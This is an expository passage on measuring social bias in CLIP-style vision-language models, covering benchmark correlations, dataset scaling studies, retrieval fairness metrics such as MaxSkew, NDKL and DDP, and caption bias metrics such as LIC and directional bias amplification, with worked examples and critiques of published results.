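Developers often choose a model by its ImageNet accuracy. Sarridis and colleagues examined whether more accurate models are also less biased by comparing the properties of 194 models with their scores on ImageNet and two bias tests. One of the bias tests is the CelebA hair-colour test, where blond men are usually the worst-scoring group.

The second, UrbanCars, contains artificial images, each made by pasting a car and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, onto a city or country background. The model has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Combining car, background and object gives eight subgroups, and the hard cases include a pickup truck beside a traffic light on a city street.

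The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last two rows come from a second run with 80 prompt templates for the bias tests.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters (80 templates) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
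| Amount of training data (80 templates) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Larger models are more accurate on ImageNet, but size is a very poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars. Enlarging the image encoder while keeping the rest the same lowered UrbanCars scores by 4.2 points on average, but the changes varied widely and were split almost evenly between gains and losses.

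Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weakening correlation to the number of misleading cues, one in CelebA and two in UrbanCars. But the two tests differ in almost everything else, so comparing them proves little. The results within UrbanCars are better evidence. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did. For training data, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models seem to use context better, which helps only when the context is reliable.

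UrbanCars measures whether a model relies on surroundings, which is one way social bias can arise. For example, a model might label a woman in a hospital corridor a nurse because of the corridor. But UrbanCars contains no protected attribute, and mistaking a pickup truck for a sedan harms nobody. It also does not test whether a model links crime to race. Its results only weakly predict those of the hair test, since only six models were in the top 20 on both, compared with about two expected by chance. An evaluator choosing a model for photographs of people should give the CelebA column more weight, although it covers only one attribute of celebrities' hair.

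### More data or better data

Sarridis and colleagues also credit the selection of training data. On UrbanCars, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an uncurated collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but their other results make that doubtful. Models trained on DFN-2B, which was filtered the same way as DFNDR-2B but without the added step of dataset reinforcement, averaged only 62.8%. The unfiltered CommonPool-1B and its filtered counterpart, DataComp-1B, tied at 62.0%. On the hair test, however, the filtered set led by 81.1% to 52.7%. Filtering may well help, but how much depends on the filter and the test.

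A larger dataset can also make harmful associations worse. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs with models of the same design trained on two billion. They used 597 standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database and replaced the fourteen race and gender labels of the original audit with one, "human being". These are the shares of men whom each model labelled "criminal":

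| Model | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

More data lowered the rates for both smaller models but raised them steeply for the largest. For ViT-B/32, the rate fell for both groups but much more for White men than for Black men, so the gap between them grew from 10 to 46 percentage points.

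The increase for ViT-L/14 is less clear than it looks, because the list also contained "suspicious person". When the dataset grew, the share of Black men with that label fell by about 65 percentage points, while the share labelled "human being" barely changed, so one crime-related label had mostly replaced another. Pooling the crime-related labels, as the original audit did, would shift the main result from Black men to White women. The pooled rate for Black men hardly changes, while the rate for White women rises by about 55 points because many of them lost the label "human being".

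Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changing the labels, the template or the model can reverse such results, but they argue that they found severe bias with the most ordinary choices available. That is a fair reason for concern about these models, but it doesn't show that dataset size has a general effect. The comparison covers three model designs, and the larger dataset also had a looser filter, accepting pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28 instead of 0.30.

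Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained SigLIP models on one, ten and 100 billion image-text pairs, drawing the smaller sets at random from the largest and keeping the amount of computation equal. Going to 100 billion reduced the differences in accuracy between regions and income levels but had no effect on the association between gender and occupation. This fits both earlier studies reasonably well. More data supplies more examples of whatever the model fails to recognise, which helps on tests with correct answers. But collecting more pages of the same kind also repeats the associations that people make on the web, in the same proportions. In LAION-400M, for example, Girrbach and colleagues found that Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about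 three times as often as expected from their share of the images, and Black people about one and a half times as often.

The source of a model's pretraining data may affect bias more than the quantity. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reaches that conclusion from embedding tests on 131 models, as do Al Sahili and colleagues from harmful-label tests on CLIP and OpenCLIP. In the second study, the effect of model size varied by dataset. Moving to a larger OpenAI CLIP model raised the relative racial gap on crime labels from 1.81 to 5.28 in FairFace, but lowered it from 3.59 to 1.54 in PATA, a collection that shows people in everyday scenes. An evaluator who used only one of these datasets would therefore recommend a different model depending on which one it was.

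## Measuring bias in image retrieval

To measure bias in a search, an evaluator counts how often each group appears in the results and compares the counts with a target.

### Counting men and women in the top ten

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested CLIP with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They replaced or deleted gendered words, so that "a man" on a moped became "a person", and used each caption as a search query. An image counted as male if its human-written captions contained words like "man" and no female words, and as female in the opposite case. Images with both kinds of word, or neither, did not count. With $N_m$ male and $N_f$ female images in the top *K* results, the score for a query *c* is

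$$\Delta_K(c) = \frac{N_m - N_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

The score is 1 if all the counted images are male, −1 if all are female, and 0 if there are none. On a set of 1,000 COCO images, CLIP's top-ten score averaged 0.265 over all queries. Wang and colleagues describe this as about 6.4 men in ten, but the formula gives 6.3, and this proportion counts only images with a gender label, not all ten results. On Flickr30K, another captioned collection, the score was 0.359, or 68% men.

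Ali and colleagues object that the study doesn't account for the proportion of men and women in the collection. In COCO-gender, the labelled COCO subset, 67% of the people are men. If Wang and colleagues' test images have a similar mix, a random selection from them would score about 0.34, so CLIP's results would contain a smaller share of men than the collection does. The imbalance would then come from the collection rather than the model.

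They also object to averaging the scores, because opposite stereotypes cancel out and a low average can hide strong bias in every query. Suppose a search for "homemaker" returns nine women and one man, and a search for "technician" returns nine men and one woman. The scores are −0.8 and 0.8, so their average is 0, the same as for a model that returned five women and five men for each search.

The average also depends on *K*. It rose from 0.09 for the first result alone to 0.265 for the first ten. Wang and colleagues recommend using ten because scores based on fewer than five images varied more. Part of the rise probably comes from the definition, because a query scores 0 when no returned image counts as male or female, and this is most likely with only one image.

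### Skew

Taking the largest departure from the target for each query before averaging prevents this cancellation. The usual metrics of this kind come from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed them at LinkedIn to check how its search tool ranks job candidates. For group *i*, let $s_i$ be its share of the top *k* results and $t_i$ its target share:

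$$\mathrm{Skew}_i@k = \ln\frac{s_i}{t_i}, \qquad \mathrm{MaxSkew}@k = \max_i\, \mathrm{Skew}_i@k$$

Skew is 0 at the target, positive above it and negative below it. Because of the logarithm, twice the target and half the target are equally far from 0. MaxSkew is the skew of the most over-represented group, and MinSkew is the skew of the most under-represented one. With a target of 0.5 for each group, the "homemaker" and "technician" searches each have a MaxSkew of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, so their average MaxSkew is also 0.59.

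In Geyik and colleagues' example, men make up 40% of the qualified candidates but only 20% of the top 100, so the skew for men is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, the base-10 logarithm, although its formula uses the natural logarithm. Code that follows the formula will therefore not match the example.

MaxSkew ignores the order of images within the top *k*. Five men followed by five women score the same as five of each in alternation, although many users will look only at the first few results. Geyik and colleagues therefore propose a second metric, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). It compares the mix of groups with the target after the first result, after the first two, and so on to the end of the list, and then takes a weighted average:

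$$\mathrm{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_j s_j^{(i)}\ln\frac{s_j^{(i)}}{t_j}, \qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *n* is the length of the list and $s_j^{(i)}$ is group *j*'s share of the first *i* results. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The weight is 1 for the first position, 0.5 for the third and 0.29 for the tenth. When the target is equal shares, the list with five men first has an NDKL of 0.48 and the alternating list has an NDKL of 0.16. MaxSkew is 0 for both.

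Even the alternating list doesn't reach 0, because the first result alone can't contain equal numbers of men and women. This has less effect on the score in long lists. NDKL also can't show which group the ranking favours, since swapping all the men and women leaves the score unchanged when the target is equal shares of each.

The same change can increase measured bias on one of the two metrics and reduce it on the other. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, one debiasing method raised CLIP's gender MaxSkew on UTKFace from 0.114 to 0.179 but lowered its NDKL from 0.080 to 0.062.

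### Ranking metrics for CLIP

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, introduced these metrics to research on CLIP. They searched the FairFace and UTKFace datasets with phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", choosing adjectives that should have nothing to do with gender or race. They settled on NDKL and MaxSkew@1000, which were steadier than an embedding association test whose result changed sign between the two datasets and after small changes in wording.

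For gender on FairFace, the nine models had MaxSkew scores from 0.185 to 0.292. Multiplying the target share by *e* to the power of the skew converts a score into a share of the results. With a target of 50% for each gender, these scores mean that 60–67% of the top 1,000 faces belonged to one gender. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 0.233, or about 63%.

MaxSkew has since become a standard metric, and Girrbach and colleagues list several later papers that use it. Ali and colleagues criticise Berg and colleagues for relying on ranking metrics without testing demographic parity or equal opportunity. Omitting the parity test matters little in a balanced collection, where independence and diversity coincide, but much more in an unbalanced one.

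### Comparing the results with the rest of the collection

The DDP used for classification is a poor measure of parity in search, because a search selects only a small share of the images. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs is half men and half women, and a search returns 100 photographs, all of men. The search has selected 2% of the men and none of the women, so DDP is only 0.02.

Ali and colleagues use a different version for retrieval, adapted from work on European non-discrimination law. It compares each group's share of the returned images with its share of the images left behind. Let *K* be the set of returned images, *Z* the whole collection, and $K_i$ and $Z_i$ the images of group *i* in each:

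$$d_i = \frac{|K_i|}{|K|} - \frac{|Z_i|-|K_i|}{|Z|-|K|}, \qquad \mathrm{DDP} = \max_{i,j}\,|d_i - d_j|$$

The search that returned 100 men now scores 1.01. With two groups, this metric can reach 2 if a search returns every man in the collection and nobody else, although Ali and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1.

If *N* is the size of the collection, *k* the number of returned images, and $p_i$ the share of the collection that belongs to group *i*, the formula simplifies to

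$$\mathrm{DDP} = \frac{N}{N-k}\,\max_{i,j}\,\bigl|(s_i-p_i)-(s_j-p_j)\bigr|$$

Retrieval DDP is therefore 0 exactly when each group's share of the results equals its share of the collection. An evaluator with true labels can also test equal opportunity by applying the same formula to only the images that match the query.

For objective tasks where the purpose is diversity, Ali and colleagues instead measure the gap among correct results. If $K^+$ contains the returned images that fit the query and $K^+_i$ those of group *i*, the gap is

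$$\max_{i,j}\frac{\bigl|\,|K^+_i|-|K^+_j|\,\bigr|}{|K^+|}$$

If a search for doctors returns 12 male doctors, 6 female doctors and 2 people who are not doctors, the gap is (12 − 6)/18, or 0.33.

The test of CLIP covered nine of the professions in IdenProf, leaving out firefighters because their faces are often hidden. The average gender gap was 0.80 in the top ten images, or nine people of one gender and one of the other, and 0.63 in the top 30. Precision was at least 97% for both, so CLIP found the right professions but showed mostly one gender for each. IdenProf has no gender labels, so one of the researchers labelled the returned images by hand. Nobody counted the men and women in the rest of the collection, so these results can't show whether CLIP added to an existing imbalance.

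### One collection, two verdicts

Suppose a collection contains 700 men and 300 women, and a search returns 100 images. The next table shows scores for three possible results. "Absolute skew" is the largest skew of any group, ignoring the sign.

| Men and women returned | Retrieval DDP | Absolute skew, equal target | Absolute skew, collection's shares as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
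| 60 and 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.51 |

The 70/30 list selects 10% of the men and 10% of the women, so it meets the independence criterion but fails the diversity criterion. The reverse is true of the 50/50 list. A 60/40 list meets neither criterion. The same conflict arises in any unbalanced collection.

The last column shows that whether skew measures diversity depends on the target. When the target is the collection's shares, skew is 0 for the same list as DDP, and the assessments of the 70/30 and 50/50 lists are reversed. Geyik and colleagues let the user choose the target, which might come from a population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. If a paper reports "skew" without stating the target, readers can't tell which criterion it tested.

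### Four formulas under similar names

Researchers have adapted skew in different ways. Some papers take the largest positive value, as Geyik and colleagues did, and others the largest absolute value. Some use equal shares as the target and others use the shares in the collection. Applied to the same collection of 700 men and 300 women, their formulas give these scores:

| Formula | Used by | 50/50 list | 70/30 list | 80/20 list |
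|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, equal target | Ali and colleagues | 0 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Signed, equal target | Hirota and colleagues | 0 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Absolute, collection's shares | *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* | 0.51 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Signed, collection's shares | *From Global to Local* | 0.51 | 0 | 0.13 |

So an 80/20 list can score anything from 0.13 to 0.92. With two groups and an equal target, the absolute version is higher whenever there is an imbalance, because the under-represented group is proportionally further from its target. Hirota and colleagues sample equal numbers of men and women before they search, which avoids the question of which target to use, but their scores still aren't comparable with absolute ones.

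The choice of target matters even with FairFace, because its groups differ in size. Ali and colleagues report that 19% of its faces are White and 11% Middle Eastern, whereas seven equal groups would each have about 14%. With an equal target, a list that matched FairFace's racial mix would have a MaxSkew of 0.29. The imbalance is much larger for age, because people in their twenties, one of nine age groups, make up 30% of the faces. A list that matched FairFace's age mix would have a MaxSkew of 0.99 with an equal target, but 0 if the target were FairFace's age distribution.

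Scores for the same model can also differ between papers that use the same metric and *k*. For CLIP ViT-B/16 and gender, Berg and colleagues report a MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233 on FairFace and 0.034 on UTKFace, while *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* reports 0.218 and 0.114. The FairFace scores are close, but the second UTKFace score is more than three times the first. Different queries, targets or subsets of UTKFace might explain this. An evaluator should rerun the baseline model instead of copying its score from another paper.

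### The score of a random ranking

An unbiased search would rarely return exactly five men and five women, just as ten coin tosses rarely produce exactly five heads. MaxSkew counts any departure from the target as bias, whichever group benefits, so its expected value is above 0 even for a random ranking. These are the approximate values for a large collection of equal-sized groups, with an equal target:

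| Images returned | Two groups | Seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.11 |

Averaging over more queries makes the average steadier but does not lower this noise floor, because each query's score is at least 0, so chance imbalances towards men and towards women can't cancel out. With Wang and colleagues' signed score, chance imbalances can cancel, but so can opposite stereotypes. Publishing each group's signed skew for every query along with the average MaxSkew is therefore worthwhile.

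Berg and colleagues' bias score of 0.034 on UTKFace is close to the 0.025 expected from a random ranking. Their debiasing method, which adds learned tokens to the query, lowered the score by 37% when trained on FairFace, to about 0.021, slightly below the random level. There was very little measurable bias to remove, so the percentage is not good evidence that the method works on a new collection.

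The number of groups also affects comparisons between attributes. With equal target proportions, MaxSkew can reach ln 7 = 1.95 for FairFace's seven race groups but only ln 2 = 0.69 for its two gender groups, and chance alone produces a higher score with seven groups. Berg and colleagues report a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender on FairFace and conclude that the racial bias is more than twice as large. However, the race score is 28% of its maximum and the gender score is 34%. Dividing by the maximum isn't a perfect correction, but I don't think the raw scores support the claim that CLIP is more biased by race than by gender.

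An evaluator can find a baseline for any collection by shuffling the images a few thousand times and computing the same score for each shuffled list. This baseline accounts for group sizes, the target and *k*, and the method also works for NDKL and DDP. A model's score is little evidence of bias unless it is clearly higher than the scores of most shuffled lists.

### When a group is missing from the results

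If a group has no images in the results, its skew is the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. This affects the signed and absolute versions very differently.

Signed MaxSkew measures only the most overrepresented group, so it can be low even when a search returns nobody from another group. Suppose the results contain six of seven racial groups in equal numbers and nobody from the seventh. If the target is equal representation, MaxSkew is ln(7/6), or about 0.15, which is barely above the noise floor for 1,000 images. MinSkew would reveal the omission, but papers on CLIP report it less often.

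Absolute skew becomes infinite when a group's share of the results is zero, so the evaluator has to replace the zero with a small number. Ali and colleagues don't state which number they used, but their results suggest it was 0.01. For the top ten faces in FairFace, they report a race skew of 2.66, with no variation between queries, for CLIP and five of the seven debiased versions. A share of 0.01 and a target of one seventh give this same score.

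Those identical scores mean only that every top ten lacked at least one racial group. A random selection of ten faces from seven equal groups would lack at least one group about 90% of the time. The metric also gives 2.66 both to a list that lacks one group and to a list that contains only one group, so at this length it can't distinguish a nearly ideal result from the worst possible one.

For gender, the scores are more informative. CLIP's average skew in the top ten was 2.47. A list with nine people of one gender and one of the other scores 1.61, so some searches must have returned only one gender. With a replacement value of 0.01, such a search scores 3.91, which implies that more than a third of the searches did so. A smaller replacement value would have raised the average even if the search results were the same. The number of searches with a missing group is easier to interpret and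 doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant.

### How many results to count

Geyik and colleagues suggest choosing *k* to match what users see, for instance 25 if a page shows 25 results. Small values best reflect the user's experience but give the noisiest scores. MaxSkew@1000 is much less noisy, but few people look at 1,000 images, and hundreds of later images may dilute strong bias on the first page. NDKL only partly solves this problem, because the first ten positions in a list of 1,000 together carry less than 4% of the weight. Reporting results for both a small and a large *k* shows whether the bias is concentrated at the top.

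As *k* approaches the size of the collection, the model's ranking has less effect on skew. A search that returns everything has the same skew for every model, and the distortion begins well before that point. In the collection of 700 men and 300 women, a search that returns 900 images can include at most 300 women, so even the ranking most favourable to women has an absolute skew of 0.41 against an equal target. In a balanced collection of 1,000, a large *k* keeps skew low instead. The top 900 can include at most 500 men, so MaxSkew can't exceed 0.11, even if the model ranks every man above every woman.

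Retrieval DDP compares the results with the images left out, so it divides by zero when a search returns the whole collection and can be high when only a few images are left out. If a search of the balanced collection returns 990 images and leaves out ten women, MaxSkew is 0.01 but DDP is 1.01, about the same as for the search that returned 100 men and no women. Keeping *k* well below the size of the smallest group avoids both problems.

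## Measuring bias in captions

Ali and colleagues gave ClipCap photographs of a man and a woman, each repairing a car. It described the man as "fixing a car" and the woman as "kneeling over a car". The difference may have arisen because CLIP's image embedding held too little information about the repair, because the mapping network lost that information, or because GPT-2 learned from its training text that women seldom fix cars. The caption would be the same in each case, so a bias score computed from captions measures bias in the whole system rather than in CLIP alone.

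Bias is harder to measure in captions than in labels or search results, because a model can describe the same picture in many different ways. Evaluators compare caption quality between groups, count wrong gender words, count how often particular words describe each group, or test whether a caption still reveals the person's gender after the gender words are removed.

### Quality scores by group

The standard quality scores compare a generated caption with captions people wrote for the same picture. BLEU and CIDEr compare short runs of words, while SPICE compares the objects and attributes the captions mention. An evaluator can average any of these scores separately for each group.

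Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, compared captions for pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned people. They paid crowdworkers to label the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO, then tested six captioning systems, none of them built on CLIP. Four of the six had CIDEr scores 1.9 to 3.2 points higher for pictures of lighter-skinned people, but SPICE showed no noticeable difference. The captions apparently identified the contents equally well for both groups, but their wording was closer to the human captions for lighter-skinned people. Part of that gap could come from the people who wrote the human captions.

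*From Global to Local* reduces the group scores to one number, a KL divergence. With $m_a$ for the average CIDEr score of group *a* and $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of groups,

$$p_a = \frac{m_a}{\sum_{a'} m_{a'}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_{a} p_a \ln\bigl(p_a\,|\mathcal A|\bigr)$$

The result is 0 when all groups have the same score. If CIDEr is 100 for men and 90 for women, the divergence is only 0.0014, and even if the women's score were 50, the divergence would be 0.057. A large gap can therefore look negligible, and the number doesn't show which group has the worse captions. Publishing the group scores avoids both problems.

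### Wrong gender words

A misgendering rate is the share of captions that use a gender word contradicting the picture's label, such as "man" for a woman. A program can find these errors with a word list. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) reported rates from 1.4% to 14.3% for nine captioners.

The gender error rate usually counts "person" as correct, so a captioner can get a perfect score by never mentioning gender. It also ignores the rest of the caption, so "A woman kneeling over a car" contains no gender error if the image shows a woman, even if the rest of the description is wrong.

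The method does not transfer well to race, which captions rarely mention. Zhao and colleagues found that COCO's human annotators used a racial term for 0.03% of people who appeared White and 0.54% of those who appeared Black. One captioning model they tested used racial or cultural terms in 14 captions, and for ten of those images, no human caption contained such a term.

### Words used for men and women in the same job

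Ali and colleagues tested ClipCap on Zhao and colleagues' labelled pictures and found no gap between men and women in BLEU, CIDEr, SPICE or two similar scores, but slightly better scores for lighter-skinned people. They then counted particular words in captions for two sets of photographs of people at work, one from a Google image search and one from IdenProf.

| Pictures | Word in the caption | Men | Women |
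|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs (Google) | "chef" | 33% | 0% |
| Chefs (Google) | "chef's" | 13% | 24% |
| Chefs (IdenProf) | "chef" | 36% | 17% |
| Chefs (IdenProf) | "kitchen" | 40% | 45% |
| Waiters (IdenProf) | "chef" | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Doctors (IdenProf) | "nurse" | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The word "chef's" appeared in phrases like "chef's hat", so ClipCap described the women's clothing without naming their job. A quality score can easily miss this because it averages over every word in the caption, and one missing noun lowers the score only slightly, especially if the human captions also omit it.

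These numbers are weak evidence of how large the gap is. Ali and colleagues call the IdenProf results preliminary and say that the Google set was not really suitable, partly because it sometimes showed women as cartoons. The 0% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many women were in the set. If ClipCap used "chef" for a third of women, there would still be about a 13% chance that it used the word for none of the women in a set of five.

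For IdenProf, CLIP supplied the gender labels, so the labels and captions can share errors. If CLIP tends to label women in chef's hats as men, the people still labeled as women will be those who look least like chefs, and the measured gap will be too large.

The evidence that debiasing helps captions is even weaker, because Ali and colleagues tested it on only a few hand-picked pictures. Training ClipCap on gender-neutral captions fixed the misgendering in the captions for those pictures, and debiasing CLIP's embeddings as well seemed to produce more words like "doctor" and "hospital" for women.

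### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Leakage in Captioning (LIC) measures bias in the whole sentence. Hirota and colleagues replace every gender word in the generated captions with the same neutral marker, then train a classifier to predict the person's gender from the remaining words. They train a second classifier on human captions of the same pictures, masked in the same way. If gender is easier to predict from the generated captions, the captioner has amplified the bias in the human ones.

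Let $\hat y$ be a masked generated caption, *a* the true gender, $\hat f$ the classifier's guess and $\hat s_a$ its confidence in the true gender. For *N* captions,

$$\mathrm{LIC}_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(\hat y,a)} \hat s_a(\hat y)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat f(\hat y)=a], \qquad \mathrm{LIC} = \mathrm{LIC}_M - \mathrm{LIC}_D$$

where $\mathrm{LIC}_D$ is the same average for the human captions. A wrong guess scores 0, and a correct one scores the classifier's confidence. Here is an invented example with four pictures:

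| Person | Human caption, masked | Score | Generated caption, masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | "someone leaning on a wall" | 0.6 | "someone leaning on a motorcycle" | 0.9 |
| Man | "someone making pasta" | 0 | "someone standing in a kitchen" | 0 |
| Woman | "someone fixing a lamp" | 0 | "someone holding a hair dryer" | 0.9 |
| Woman | "someone with an umbrella" | 0.8 | "someone in a dress with an umbrella" | 0.8 |

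The averages are 0.35 and 0.65, so LIC is 0.30, or 30 on the usual scale of 100. With equal numbers of men and women, captions that reveal nothing about gender would average 0.25, or 25, because the classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence.

All nine captioners had a positive LIC for gender, from 3.7 to 11.8. Equalizer, which trains a captioner to choose gender words by looking at the person, had the highest score. It lowered the misgendering rate from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, so an evaluation that measured only misgendering would have missed the increase. Hirota and colleagues suggest that after the model chose "woman", it added words associated with women even when the picture didn't support them.

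LIC depends on how the classifier represents the sentence. When the researchers replaced their sentence encoder with a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, the lowest score fell from 3.7 to −0.8, which changed that captioner's result from amplifying bias to slightly reducing it. Equalizer had the worst score with both encoders.

Zhao and colleagues had found a similar reversal for skin tone. They selected 876 images in which the scenes looked alike for lighter- and darker-skinned people, and measured how well a classifier could use the captions to tell the groups apart. Their metric was AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. With sentence embeddings, AUC was 68.9 for human captions and 52 to 56 for generated ones. With a list of common words, it was 61.8 for human captions and 63 to 68 for generated ones. The captioning models seem to have described both groups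 similarly but in slightly different words, such as "road" more often for darker-skinned people and "street" for lighter-skinned people.

Human captions also have a larger vocabulary, which could distort the comparison. Hirota and colleagues therefore use a placeholder for any human word that the captioner never uses. Nair, Tokas and Kerner object in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) that this can erase bias from the human captions. If a captioner uses neither "tire" nor "diaper", then "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" become the same phrase. Substituting the nearest word that the captioner does use raised the human captions' leakage score by 4–6% on average, which would lower LIC.

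### Finding the source of the leakage

To find out which part of a captioner causes leakage, Hirota and colleagues covered the person and the object most strongly linked to gender, then generated new captions. For two captioners, $\mathrm{LIC}_M$ fell from 44.4 to 37.2 and from 48.5 to 39.0. Both scores were still far above 25, so the researchers concluded that the language model produces much of the bias.

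That conclusion goes too far, because the rest of the scene was still visible and COCO's backgrounds also contain gender cues. The human captions scored about 39 too, so covering the person and object removed roughly all the bias that the captioners had added beyond the human level. Neither captioner used CLIP, but the same test would work on ClipCap, which does. An evaluator could also keep the mapping network and language model fixed and change only the image embedding.

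### The direction of an association

If a captioner writes "a woman with a hair dryer" too often, it may be adding hair dryers to pictures of women or women to pictures of hair dryers. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, measure the two separately. Their score for the effect of a group *a* on a task or object *t* is

$$\mathrm{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}(2u_{at}-1)\,\Delta_{at}, \qquad \Delta_{at}=P(\hat t\mid a)-P(t\mid a)$$

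The sizes of the two sets are $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal T|$, and $\hat t$ means the model predicts *t*. The term $u_{at}$ is 1 if *a* and *t* occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. A positive score means the model strengthens the existing pattern. For the opposite direction, $\Delta_{at}$ becomes $P(\hat a\mid t)-P(a\mid t)$.

Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting, and the model predicts painting for 34 of the women and 8 of the men. The rate rises by 0.10 for women and falls by 0.05 for men. The data associates painting with women, so both changes strengthen that pattern, and the score is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075.

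Measuring gender errors separately from object errors can change what a developer decides to fix. An earlier metric showed that an image-recognition model had strengthened the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men, but labelled the person a man in 78% of keyboard pictures, when the true share was 70%. A developer would therefore need to fix the gender predictions rather than the keyboard detector.

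This score can miss bias when the training data is exactly balanced, because every $u_{at}$ is then 0 and a 10-point rise for women and a 10-point fall for men cancel out. *DPA* (2024) proposes a directional metric that also works on balanced data.

Both metrics count words from a fixed list, so they treat "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities, but "cooking" and "not cooking" as the same one. Nair and colleagues tested the metrics on human captions in which beds, frisbees and umbrellas appeared equally often with men and women, but the verbs differed. At the strongest setting, 45 of 50 captions about men used one verb and 45 of 50 about women used the other. Both directional metrics still showed no bias, whereas LIC and a new metric called DBAC detected it.

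DBAC combines a gender classifier like LIC's with a separate score for each direction. By this measure, eight of 13 captioners amplified the effect of objects on gender, but all 13 reduced the effect of gender on objects. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the LIC results, and the formula may explain why. DBAC multiplies the classifier's accuracy by how often the captions mention an object, so a captioner can appear to reduce bias just by leaving objects out. For example, if a captioner mentions guitars half as often as people do and gender is equally easy to guess, DBAC is (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1) = −0.33.

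### When the quality score has its own bias

CLIPScore rates a caption by the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption. It needs no human-written captions for comparison, but it can reproduce CLIP's errors. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIPScore on 92,049 pictures of people, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each picture had a correct caption, such as "a woman who is a dentist", and a version with the wrong gender.

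CLIPScore ranked the correct caption higher significantly more often for one gender than the other on 54.9% of these concepts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. It was more accurate for women with "makeup artist" and "necklace", and for men with "miner" and "basketball". The test is effectively zero-shot gender classification with the concept named in the prompt, so it shows directly that CLIP's errors pass into the score. CIDEr and four similar scores showed no bias, but the design guaranteed this because the reference caption always contained the correct gender word.

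Qiu and colleagues then corrected the gender errors in captions from FIBER, a strong captioning model. On their own pictures, CLIPScore was higher for the uncorrected caption 53.7% of the time. On COCO, the correction raised CIDEr from 132.2 to 147.0, while CLIPScore went from 76.3 to 76.2. FIBER had already got these pictures wrong, so they may have been unusually hard for CLIP too.

A captioner trained to maximise CLIPScore can pick up the metric's bias. After this training, FIBER's misgendering rate rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on the researchers' pictures. On COCO it rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Rewarding CIDEr instead lowered the COCO rate to 1.2%.

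The proposed remedy is to add CLIPScore and CIDEr together. The sum showed no gender bias in the test and agreed with human ratings better than either score alone. But it requires human captions again, and CIDEr largely determines the result. The sum favoured the corrected COCO captions by 14.7 points, with CIDEr contributing 14.8 and CLIPScore −0.1.

Bias therefore needs to be measured separately, alongside quality. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) reports both, using CLIPScore and three text-based scores for quality, and LIC and misgendering for bias.

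### Captions from recent multimodal models

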